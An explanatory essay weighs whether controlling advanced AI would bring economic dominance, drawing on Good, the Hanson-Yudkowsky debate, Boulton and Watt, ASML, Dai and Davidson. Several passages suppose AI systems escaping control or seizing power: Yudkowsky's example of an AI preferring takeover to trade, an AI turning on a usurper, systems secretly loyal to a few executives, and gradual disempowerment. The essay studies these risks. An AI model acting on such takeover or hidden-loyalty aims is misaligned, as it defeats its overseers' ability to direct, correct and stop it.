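# Would control of advanced AI bring economic dominance, and could people keep that control?

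## The two questions and the terms they use

Arguments about who would gain from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually rest on two claims. The first is that whoever controls the most capable systems will dominate the economy. The second, often unstated, is that somebody will control them. The mathematician I. J. Good connected the two in one remark in 1965.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James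 Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that writers who quote the passage tend to leave out this condition.

An owner gains power from a system only if the system does what the owner wants. Good's argument seems to guarantee that power to whoever builds the machine only if we ignore his proviso. For example, a drug company whose AI could design profitable medicines needs the system to work on the medicines it chooses, report the results truthfully and stop when told. If the system does none of this, the company owns it and pays for its electricity but earns nothing from it.

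The dependence is a matter of degree. A system that misreads one request in twenty can still earn money by drafting letters, because a person reads them before they go out. Someone who meant to use AI to take over a market or a government would need a far more obedient system. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes among its reasons why power might stay spread out that people who doubt their systems' aims will deploy them less, and that a would-be usurper may hold back because the AI might turn on him. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among his papers, Good himself had come to suspect that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

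### Ownership, control and alignment

A driving-school car illustrates the differences between four terms. *Ownership* is a legal claim to a system and its earnings, like the school's claim to the car and the lesson fees. *Control* is the ability to set what a system does, correct it and stop it. The instructor has control through choosing the route and having a second brake pedal. If that pedal broke, the instructor would have less control, but the school would still own the car. *Alignment* is a match between what a system aims at and what some person or group wants it to aim at, as when the pupil wants to reach the same place as the instructor. *Corrigibility* is a disposition to accept correction and shutdown, as when the pupil lets the instructor brake without resisting.

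Researchers define control differently. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define it narrowly as operational work, done before or while a system runs, to prevent failures. They call work that comes afterwards or at the level of policy oversight, which includes accident reports, liability and appeals to a human reviewer. They draw on an older definition from the study of company boards, in which control is the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". A board that reads a quarterly report on its AI systems therefore has oversight, but the firm lacks control if nobody in it can halt a system in the middle of a task. Manheim and Homewood also warn about the "human in the loop" whose only job is to approve a decision that the software has already made.

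Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from the people and not from the machine. To be in control, on their account, is to be able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. That takes four things:

- the ability to set goals and change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
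- sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts and the goals of the whole.

They therefore treat alignment as one part of control. They add that control always belongs to a particular party at a particular level, so a company may control a situation that its customers do not. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, as when courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence lose some control over their cases.

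The narrower sense of control works better for judging an owner's power because it lets control and alignment vary separately. Engineers can control a badly aligned system if they can watch it and stop it in time. Owners may also have no way to turn off a system that shares their aims, and not mind until they change their minds. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, discusses a case of this kind. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that aligned AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources among people, which Barak finds rather close to a benevolent dictatorship.

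Good's wording shifted from alignment to control. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". By 1965 he was writing about an odd sort of control, in which the machine has to supply the method, so people would need a corrigible machine before they knew how to control it.

### Losing control, suddenly or by degrees

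*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter to them. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible" (quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, 2026).

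The European and Safety Report definitions of loss of control differ widely. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) considers a system that acts unreliably but that its operators can easily bring back under control. The European definition covers this case and the Safety Report's does not, so products already on sale could count as a loss of control under the European definition but hardly under the Safety Report's. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, with a chatbot that bypasses a guardrail at the mild end. Lasting loss of control matters most for the question of dominance, because a firm can earn well from a product that misbehaves until engineers patch it, but can hardly build a lasting lead on one that it cannot bring back under control.

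People can also lose control gradually. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a separate entry for "passive loss of control", in which people adopt AI so broadly, and rely on it so heavily for decisions, that they undermine their own control. A small-scale example is a household that has followed satellite navigation for ten years and can no longer cross town without it.

In this gradual case, legal ownership and effective control separate without anyone seizing anything. Shareholders keep their shares and still receive dividends, but decisions move to systems that no one in the firm can check in time, or switch off without ruining the business. Those shareholders would rank among the most powerful people alive if power were measured by legal ownership alone. Chin and colleagues summarise work by Jan Kulveit and others on "gradual disempowerment", in which the economy, culture and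 the state each drift away from human preferences until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

### Who the holder might be

Companies have the most advanced AI today. 80,000 Hours expects governments to seek more control as the systems grow more capable, perhaps by merging the work into a single national or international project. Control could also rest with a group much smaller than a company or a state. If AI systems replace most of an organisation's staff, and security rules restrict the best models to a few executives or officials, those few hold the power regardless of who owns the organisation. They might even train a system they don't own to be secretly loyal to them, which would give them strong control over it.

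The economic side of the debate has a vocabulary of its own.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do | One recruit who could fill any desk job in the building |
| Superintelligence | AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field | A chess program's lead over a grandmaster, extended to law, medicine and engineering |
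| AI labour | Work that AI systems do in place of human workers | Software that answers the calls a call centre used to take |
| General-purpose technology | A technology that most of the economy uses and that prompts further inventions, such as steam power | Electricity, which lit the house and then made the refrigerator possible |
| Rent | Income above what it takes to keep an input in use, which its owner earns because the input is scarce or protected | The extra that the only kiosk on a beach can charge for cold water |
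| Diffusion | The spread of a technology to users and rivals through sale, copying, imitation or theft | A restaurant's popular dish turning up on menus across town |
| Open-weight model | A model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that others can run and modify it | A published recipe, which any cook can follow or change |
| Instrumental goal | Something sought because it helps with many other goals, such as money or staying switched on | Saving before knowing what the money is for |

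### How much is dominance?

People who expect a leader in AI to "dominate" can mean different things. Some mean that the leader would make high profits every year, like the only petrol station on a desert road. Others mean that it would produce most of the world's output. A few mean world domination, where the leader decides what happens everywhere and nobody can stop it.

*Economic dominance*, strictly, is a lead in output or productive capacity so large and lasting that rivals cannot contest it. A mill owner has it on a small scale if he owns the town's houses, shop and land, so that no second employer can open. High profits alone are not enough, and the clearest case is a lasting majority of world output. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead sufficient for complete control of the world a *decisive strategic advantage*. Rivals could still act, but they could not stop a competent leader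 from taking control.

The newest of these terms, *decisive economic advantage*, comes from RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). In it, Tobias Sytsma models when an early lead in AGI fades and when economic feedback widens it until the follower cannot restore the balance. The second case resembles the board game Monopoly, where early properties bring in money to buy houses, which bring in more money.

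As a baseline, 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. For companies, it compares the $680 billion revenue of Walmart, the largest company by revenue, with world output of $110 trillion, which gives about 0.6%. This overstates Walmart's share, because output counts only the value that a firm adds, and a retailer passes most of its revenue on to suppliers.

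A company would therefore have to grow much more than a country to reach a majority of world output. A country with a quarter of world output produces a third as much as everyone else together, so it would reach half if it tripled its output while the others didn't grow. (In a fictional scenario that 80,000 Hours uses as an illustration, the American economy does this by 2035.) A company of Walmart's size, even by the generous count, would have to grow about 160-fold while the rest of the world didn't grow. An AI company that made $3 trillion a year in profit, more than four times Walmart's revenue, would still have less than 3% of the world economy.

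Half of world output is also less than world domination. 80,000 Hours treats it only as the starting point from which a country or company might "outgrow the world" and end up with more than 99% of resources. Some routes to political power don't depend on output at all, such as a coup that uses military AI.

### Where the main positions stand

Answering one question does not settle the other. *Decisive Economic Advantage* and *Extreme power concentration* both take seriously the possibility that a leader could keep control of its AI systems and widen its lead over everyone else. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes that the lead would widen. The United States had about ten times China's computing infrastructure for AI and drew $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion, but according to the paper no durable gap in capability followed. Others dispute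 that a leader could keep control. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, for example, sets out five conditions for control and doubts that superintelligent systems would meet them.

In the table the columns concern what control would bring to anyone who had it, and the rows concern whether anyone does.

| | Control would bring dominance | Control would not bring dominance |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep control** | The holder comes to dominate: the outcome that RAND models and 80,000 Hours fears | Rivals catch up and the gains spread: *Mutually Assured Deregulation* |
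| **People lose control** | The power is real but no person holds it: Good in 1998, Aguirre | No one leads for long, and people lose their grip all the same: gradual disempowerment among many competing firms and states |

*All Watched Over* is harder to place because Barak writes mostly about what people should choose. He worries that concentration, in a few companies or in the AI itself, could be the default path, but he says it is not inevitable. He wants no single entity in charge, so the outcome he hopes for belongs in the top right.

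Gradual disempowerment could also be placed further to the left. 80,000 Hours observes that the forces that might slowly disempower everyone might instead disempower all but a handful of people, who would hold extreme power. The outcome depends on whether those few people can still correct and stop the systems that act on their behalf.

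## The comparison with owning a unique productive tool

If people kept control of an advanced AI system, its owner would have a productive tool that competitors lack. Many firms have had such a tool, and they have often grown rich without taking over the economy. In a November 2008 online debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson used this record to question whether a small team with advanced AI could take over the economy.

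### UberTool and Engelbart

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson starts from tools that help people improve other tools. A better lathe, for example, makes parts for a better drill, which helps build the next lathe. When such loops are short and each tool greatly helps improve the next, the whole set can improve quickly for a while, but these bursts usually run out. Hanson counts at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

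He then asks the reader to judge a business plan as a venture capitalist would. An imaginary firm, UberTool Corp, has found a promising set of tools and plans to spend millions using them to rapidly improve one another. It may sell some minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. Once its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries, it will suddenly expand and "take over the world". Even a tiny chance of such a large gain might justify investing, so Hanson asks what would convince an investor that the firm had that chance.

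His test case is Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer best known for inventing the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to augment human intellect, by which he meant "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation" (quoted in Nielsen 2015). His team would build computer tools, use them to build better ones, and repeat the process. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco.

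Hanson acknowledges that Engelbart never claimed his team might take over the world. But few teams have had such a head start on such a general technology, and this one displaced almost nothing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson argues in *Friendly Teams* (2008) that to be effective, most tools need not just a few key insights but also thousands of small ones, which usually build up across a large community of builders and users. He doubts that Engelbart would have gained much from traveling forward in time to see modern tools demonstrated.

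### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have pulled off an UberTool, but he blamed the kind of tool Engelbart had. He put most weight on two factors. *Cumulative advantage* means that earlier wins help a competitor win again. *Recursivity* is the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A mouse and a word processor have little recursivity, because they help a researcher type up ideas but hardly help her have them. Yudkowsky wrote that if Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20% would really be 2%.

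Progress made elsewhere dilutes the gain further. If a firm creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up the total by 0.5%. Yudkowsky also imagines a team whose 50% productivity boost leads to another 10% boost and then another 1%. The team ends up about 1.7 times as productive, which is too little to compete with an outside world that has a thousand times as many brains.

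He compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each fission sets off *k* more. If *k* is 0.2, one unit of improvement brings 0.2 units more, then 0.04, and the total settles at 1.25. The chain sustains itself only if *k* reaches 1. Yudkowsky thought that human brains had taken over from other animals because their advantages fed back in this way, and he expected the same of an AI that could improve itself.

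Hanson did not see why AI systems should have more cumulative advantage than teams of humans and their tools. He pointed out that many innovations have widened the range of things people can improve, and asked why only changes to a mind should be called "recursive". He also found it hard to believe Yudkowsky's suggestion that modern computers had made office workers only 10% more productive. Yudkowsky answered that most office work was irrelevant because what mattered was how much of the gain went into better tools for making tools. Their disagreement depends on this point, and Engelbart's failure does not settle it, because people still had to do the inventing when they used his tools.

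They agreed on much of the rest. Hanson had listed factors that affect how far the best firm in a contest pulls ahead, and Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. The table below gives the main factors they discuss.

| Factor | Effect on the leader's gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal resources | Widens | Firms that start with different means get different results |
| Cumulative advantage | Widens | Past wins bring resources for the next contest |
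| Grabbing a resource first | Widens | The first to arrive can defend something worth far more than it cost |
| Lumpy design | Widens | Quality depends on a few crucial choices, which a firm gets right or wrong |
| Recursivity | Widens | Output quickly becomes input |
| Interdependence | Narrows | A winner that buys from other firms shares its gains with them |
| Information leaks and shared standards | Narrows | Rivals can see what the best firm does and copy it |
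| Antitrust action | Narrows | Society stops a few firms from winning too much |
| Many niches | Narrows | Each competitor can survive by serving different customers |

Hanson thought that farming and industry produced much less unequal results than the origin of life, whose winners seem to have eliminated every other form of life. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily.

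### The limit on what an owner can charge

A tool's owner can charge no more than the tool saves the user over the next-best alternative. Suppose a job costs a factory 60 with the tool, before it pays the owner anything, and 100 in total with a rival's tool. The factory will pay the owner at most 40, because above that the rival's tool is cheaper. If the rival improves its tool and the job's total cost with it falls to 70, the most the owner can charge falls by three-quarters, to 10, even though the owner's tool works as well as before.

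Keeping the tool in-house, as UberTool planned to, does not remove the limit. A firm that does the job itself for 60 still can't charge more than 100 for it, so it makes at most 40. If no rival tool exists, the customer's alternative may be to go without. If the job is worth 80 to the customer, the owner makes at most 20. An AI company's prices depend in the same way on how far its model is ahead of the next-best one.

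The total also depends on how much work the tool can do. A tool that cuts costs by 40% on work that makes up 2% of all costs in an economy saves 0.8% of all costs. The owner cannot collect more than that from existing work, even if users keep none of the savings. Dominance would take a large margin on a large part of the economy, and rivals would have to stay behind for a long time.

### Boulton and Watt

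In the 1770s James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton began selling an improved steam engine to mines in Cornwall, which needed pumps to keep out water. According to *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*, the mines paid for building the engines, and the partners supplied drawings and directions. The partners received a third of the value of the fuel each engine saved compared with the older one it replaced. They were also willing to take a lump sum based on ten years' savings.

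To calculate the savings, both sides needed to know how much work the older "atmospheric" engine could do with a given amount of coal. In the summer of 1778 a committee ran trials on two engines at Poldice mine. The agreed standard was 7,037,800 pounds of water lifted one foot for each bushel of coal.

Accounts differ on how much fuel Watt's engine saved. The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Non Rotative* says it used a third of the fuel of an equivalent atmospheric engine, while Lumen Learning's *Boulton and Watt* puts the saving at about 75%. At the smaller saving, two-thirds, a mine that would have spent £3,000 a year on coal with the old engine would spend £1,000 with Watt's. The partners would receive £667 of the £2,000 saved, and the mine would keep £1,333.

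But the standard left out the improvements of the engineer John Smeaton, who had got 40 to 50% more work from the same coal. The treatise records that customers later complained about this. An engine with 50% more work per bushel would have cut the imaginary mine's coal bill to £2,000. Watt's engine would have saved only £1,000 more, and the £667 royalty was two-thirds of that. The partners could not have charged more than £1,000 a year to a mine that could get an engine as good as Smeaton's, so their royalty was much closer to the limit than "a third" suggests.

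A better rival engine would have lowered the limit again. Smiles, in *Lives of Boulton and Watt*, describes mine investors who threatened to escape the royalty by adopting an engine by the Hornblowers. The threat was weak because the Hornblowers had not yet got one to work satisfactorily, but Boulton still had to fight the investors for months, in what he described as "Boulton and Watt against all Cornwall".

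The partners also lacked the money to expand into other industries. The Hopkin Thomas Project's *Capital and Labour* describes a bank that had lent Boulton large sums and pressed for repayment just when the engine business needed more, while Boulton urged Watt to collect what the Cornish mines owed. A royalty that arrived year by year was a poor way to pay for takeovers. It also covered only savings on coal, so the partners got no share of the ore a mine could reach by draining a deeper shaft.

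### ASML

The Dutch company ASML has a stronger position than Boulton and Watt had. Its machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on computer chips. CNA's *ASML forecasts Q4 sales above expectations on AI chip demand* describes ASML as the only maker of the EUV machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

ASML's *Financial performance* reports 2025 sales of €32.7 billion and net income of €9.6 billion. Gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of making the products, was 52.8%. The company recorded sales of 48 EUV machines. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts EUV system sales at €11.6 billion, or about €240 million per machine on average.

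Even a sole supplier has to compete with the machines it has already sold. ASML's newest machine, High-NA EUV, can print smaller features but costs more than €350 million. In April 2026 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, a big ASML customer, put off using it in mass production until about 2029. IO+'s *Pressure on ASML share price due to postponement of TSMC order* (2026) reports that TSMC found the machines too expensive and planned to get further improvements from its existing EUV machines, with new transistor designs and better packaging.

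Intel and Samsung went ahead. A customer's next-best alternative depends on what it already owns. Experts cited by the Croatian site tportal, in *Europa ima najnapredniji stroj za proizvodnju čipova na svijetu*, say that firms with few older EUV machines find it easier to justify buying the new High-NA type. Four customers had ten High-NA machines in operation by September 2026, according to Huang (2026) in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*. That month, ASML and TSMC (2026) announced that TSMC intended to use the machines in high-volume production from 2030.

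Customers have much less choice about the older EUV machines. Techzine's *ASML expects first High-NA EUV-based chips within a few months* notes that Intel once stayed with the previous technology while TSMC moved to EUV, and then repeatedly lost customers to TSMC. In July 2026, *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* (Shilov, 2026) reported that ASML planned to charge more for these machines. In October, ASML (2026) reported a quarterly gross margin of 57.5% and expected demand to exceed its planned supply for 2027 and 2028, which helps it raise prices.

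ASML does not dominate the economy. It expects sales of €44 to €45 billion in 2026, or roughly $50 billion, which is less than 0.05% of world output. Part of the reason is that an EUV machine does only one step in making a chip. ASML could in principle stop selling the machines and make chips itself, as UberTool would. But a leading chip factory costs $20 to $30 billion, according to Patria.cz's *Nové stroje od ASML jsou moc drahé, tvrdí TSMC*, and ASML would also need the production skill that let TSMC do without the newest machines.

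ASML also depends on other firms, and has 5,100 suppliers according to its *2025 Annual Report*. One of them, the German firm Zeiss, makes mirrors that the High-NA machines cannot work without, according to tportal. ASML therefore faces the same kind of bargaining as its customers do. It also cannot choose its customers freely. The Bulgarian site Investor.bg, in *Поръчките на ASML надминаха очакванията*, describes limits on what ASML may sell to China, which accounted for 42% of its sales in the third quarter of 2025.

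ASML is even part of a loop of the kind that Hanson described. Its machines print the chips that run AI, and it uses AI to bring new products to market faster. In 2025 it also bought about 11% of the AI company Mistral. But the loop also includes chipmakers, data centres and AI developers, which all take a share, and ASML's competitors in other kinds of chip equipment can buy the same AI.

### Where the comparison fails

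People operate Watt's engine and ASML's machines, and people invent and build their successors. The machines also have no aims of their own. An advanced AI might differ in each of these ways, and each difference would affect how much an owner could gain.

An AI that can operate other tools could save far more than a better engine. Suppose draining a mine costs 100, with 30 spent on coal and 70 on wages and everything else. An engine that saves two-thirds of the coal saves 20. An AI that replaced most of the workers could also reduce the 70, and could do the same in any trade where people work at desks or controls. An owner that lacked a customer's skilled staff could use the AI in their place, which would weaken the obstacle that keeps ASML out of chipmaking. A reader's comment under *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson* adds that a firm with no humans involved in its work would operate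 so unusually that it might find many easy improvements nobody had discovered.

If the AI is also an inventor, Hanson's explanation of Engelbart's failure may no longer hold. Yudkowsky thought it would be "a different story" if the UberTool were itself a mind that could automate more and more of the intellectual work now done outside the firm. Much depends on where the thousands of small insights come from. If hard thinking is enough, an owner could run many copies of its AI and produce them all in-house. If they come only from using tools in real kitchens, mines and hospitals, the owner needs customers, who learn things they can take to a rival. Hanson leans towards the second view, arguing in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that most of the value in tools lies in fairly specific ones, and that innovation in intelligence should be no different.

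The AI might build the next tool as well as design it. Yudkowsky illustrated why this matters by imagining two machines sent to the past. Someone who received a modern computer in 1950 could probably not take over the world with it, because making more computers takes a supply chain of chip factories. Someone who received a factory that could assemble nearly anything from atoms, including copies of itself, might be able to, if it came with a library of designs. He concluded that races become less stable as competitors bring their supply chains in-house, since improvements no longer have to wait for outside suppliers. RAND modeled a related feedback, in which a lead widens itself. Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that futurists habitually underrate trade. Small isolated groups do become more capable, he wrote, but groups that trade do too, and they remain far ahead. For now, AI development fits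 Hanson's view, because AI makers need advanced chips and the chipmakers need ASML.

Greater ability to operate, invent and build would raise the owner's possible gains, but an AI with aims that its owner did not choose could wipe out those gains. Hanson regards the existence of such an AI as a further assumption that people who fear a takeover must defend. In a passage quoted in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, he writes that the feared system must be not "a mere tool, but a full 'agent' with its own plans, goals, and actions". It would also have to be extremely good at coordinating its enormous internal workings.

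Yudkowsky thought that an AI with the wrong aims and a decisive lead would have little reason to trade. In his illustration, the AI's payoff is 10 for sharing its technology and 1,000 for taking over. If the AI took over, the firm that won the race would be no better off than the firms that lost.

Milder cases would cost the owner money. In the earlier example, the owner could make at most 40 on each job. If the owner has to spend 15 checking that the AI did what it was told, that falls to 25. If checking costs more than 40, the owner does better with the rival's tool. Such costs are hard to know in advance. Hanson (2022) observes in *Foom update* that ways of controlling a thing usually depend on its details, and that nobody in the year 1000 could have usefully planned how to control cars.

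## The case that controlling advanced AI would bring economic dominance

People who expect advanced AI to bring dominance think its owner could copy AI labour, spend the earnings on more of it, and use it to design better successors. Boulton and Watt could not use their steam engines to design better ones, and ASML cannot quickly turn its profits into experienced engineers. They also think the owner could run a far larger firm than anyone can today, because the copies would not have their own careers to look after.

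### A workforce that pays for its own growth

A firm with AGI that wanted another hundred engineers could run another hundred copies of the same program as soon as it had the hardware. Human engineers are in limited supply, and new ones take decades to raise and train. The copies could also work around the clock, which RAND notes is about 4.2 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week works.

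A hypothetical firm has 100 AI workers. The hardware for each costs $20,000, and each earns $10,000 a year after electricity and repairs. If the firm spends all its earnings on hardware, it adds 50 workers in the first year and 75 in the second, and has about 760 after five years. But a rival that starts with 50 workers on the same terms grows at the same rate and stays half as large, so copying and reinvestment make the leader rich without widening its relative lead.

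The relative lead widens if a larger workforce also grows faster. Suppose the AI workers also do research, and the larger firm is the first to find a way to run each worker on half the hardware. An extra worker now costs it $10,000, so it doubles in a year while the smaller firm still grows by half.

The example assumes that the 760th worker earns as much as the first, but the price of their work would fall as more AI workers competed for the same jobs. An AI could also design a bridge, but someone would still have to supply the steel and build it. The strongest versions of the argument therefore assume that AI and robots can do physical work too.

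### Why firms stop growing

Reinvestment would not bring dominance if the firm became unmanageable as it grew. Size does help firms spread their fixed costs over more sales, and mergers can remove wasteful markups. Suppose a part costs 20 to make, its maker charges 60 for it, and a second firm spends 10 turning it into a finished product. A customer who would pay 50 goes without, although the product costs only 30 to make. If the two firms merge, the part costs the combined firm only 20, so it can sell to that customer at a profit.

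Companies stop growing at some point because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, attributes most of this cost to employees and owners wanting different things. Owners pay auditors to watch managers, and people who know something useful may not report it honestly. If every worker were a copy of an AGI that reliably tried to do what the chief executive wanted, nearly all of these costs would disappear and firms could grow much larger. Dai sees no efficiency reason to stop short of having copies of one AGI run the whole economy. He thinks some governments may put all their productive resources under a single AGI and outcompete countries that refuse to.

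In the comments on Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that workers with identical aims would still have to communicate. In his experience, the trouble at large companies was that the company's plan was too big and complicated to understand. Dai replied that each division could run like a separate company, with a chief executive who steps in only where coordination is worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims are the larger problem. But he still expected antitrust law to hold companies back, so he worried more about governments.

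Dai thought competition between countries would weaken such laws, since a country that enforced them would fall behind. He also cited a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future, as he was doing: many Western intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets.

### What headquarters can know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among people on the spot, who often cannot put it into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether AI changes this.

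They model a headquarters and its local managers, such as those of a café chain. A manager who owns her branch has more reason to put effort into it, because she keeps the branch if she and the chain separate. Central ownership weakens that incentive but lets headquarters coordinate the branches. Let *m* be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and let *a* be the share of that value a manager could still produce without headquarters. With two branches, central ownership is certain to produce more than local ownership if *m* is greater than 1 + 3*a*. For example, if managers could produce 20% of the value alone, central ownership would be certain to produce more if coordination raised the value of extra effort by more than 60%.

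This calculation applies only if headquarters can obtain what the managers know. If a manager knows her neighbourhood's tastes and cannot pass that knowledge on, the chain does better when she owns the branch, which is Hayek's point. AI can turn more of this knowledge into data that headquarters can store and copy.

Headquarters must also be able to use the data. If there are *N* branches and it can handle only *K* of them, the condition becomes

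*m* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *a*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

In a chain of 100 branches, with *a* still at 20%, if headquarters can handle ten branches, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by 12 before central ownership is sure to win. The figure falls to 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 branches, and to 1.2 if it can handle all 100. Central ownership can also win below these thresholds. An AI that let headquarters follow every branch at once could therefore make central ownership win even if coordination was worth no more than before.

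Older software has already had some of this effect. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that single-shop retailers' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007.

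But even Walmart is a tiny part of the world economy. Better central control helped chains displace corner shops, but several large chains kept competing with one another. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and more concentrated industries, which is a much weaker claim than Dai's. They list cases where local decisions would keep an advantage, such as rare situations with little data, jobs where a signal to headquarters takes too long, and decisions that the law reserves for people. They expect the share of the economy covered by these cases to shrink, though not necessarily steadily, because local decision-makers often do better in turbulent times.

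### Davidson's growth equation

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, applies the argument to whole countries in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He begins with recent history, in which economic output has doubled roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same.

AGI could change this because a country could spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output, which would buy more labour. Growth would then speed up over time. (Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.) He illustrates the effect with the equation

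*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*).

*Y*(*t*) is a country's output at time *t*, and *Y*₀ is its starting output. Under this equation, a country's growth rate is always a constant *k* times its output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. The table below uses *k* = 0.1 and starting outputs of 2 and 1.

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
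| 2 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 4.9 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The leader's output becomes infinite at time 5, which is impossible in a real economy. The equation can therefore describe only the growth towards whatever limit technology and resources impose.

The follower stays five units of time behind the leader for as long as the equation holds. For example, it reaches an output of 2 at time 5, five units after the leader did. The ratio between their outputs grows because the leader's output multiplies by a larger and larger factor over five units of time.

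Davidson gives a more realistic example. If one country's output is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3% a year, the larger country is about 14 years ahead. If both then follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings. The leader's output is then 128 times the follower's, which is more than 99% of the two countries' total.

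A fixed time lead eventually disappears, because the follower catches up 14 years after the leader reaches the limit and stops growing. Davidson expects a purely technological lead to end this way. He suggests that a leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space while still ahead. Most of the sun's energy is available only there, since less than a billionth of it reaches Earth. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the solar system's resources and keep them. He leaves open whether it could claim a larger share than that.

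### Trade, self-sufficiency and precedent

The equation treats each country as if it grew alone, but Davidson argues that when countries trade, the trading bloc is the unit that matters. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the other countries trade with one another but not with the United States, it starts with an output of 1 and they start with a combined output of 3. With *k* = 0.1, the United States produces 1.4 at time 3 and the others produce 30, so its share falls to less than 5%.

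A country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks AI might take the United States past half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise would take the United States from a quarter to about 70%. The comparison is loose, because Britain's rise took 400 years and ended at only 8%. A bloc may be a better candidate, since by Davidson's figures the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce slightly more than half.

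No country makes everything it needs, however. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would keep that share, and the loss might last only weeks if output was doubling that quickly. The leader could also threaten to stop trading to get better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually.

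This argument depends heavily on the assumption that every country loses the same fraction of its output. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and loses two-thirds of its output, while the other countries keep trading with one another and lose only a third of theirs. The leader's 60 becomes 20 and the others' 40 becomes about 27, so the leader's share falls to 43% and the equation favours the others. This objection is weaker when the leader is a bloc, because a bloc is more self-sufficient than a single country.

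Davidson also considers whether the winners would fear being outgrown in turn. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, nothing obvious stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. People who saw this coming might refuse to join. Davidson gives four reasons they might join anyway and finds two convincing: a shared ideology such as democracy could hold the bloc together, and within a single country the government could stop a faction from breaking away.

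### Can followers copy fast enough?

Davidson is least certain about diffusion, the spread of technology from leaders to followers. Followers can copy technologies that a leader has to discover, which is partly why China and Japan grew faster than the United States during much of the twentieth century. AI may be especially easy to copy. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1, for example, was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. Selling access to a model also gives rivals outputs they can use to train their own.

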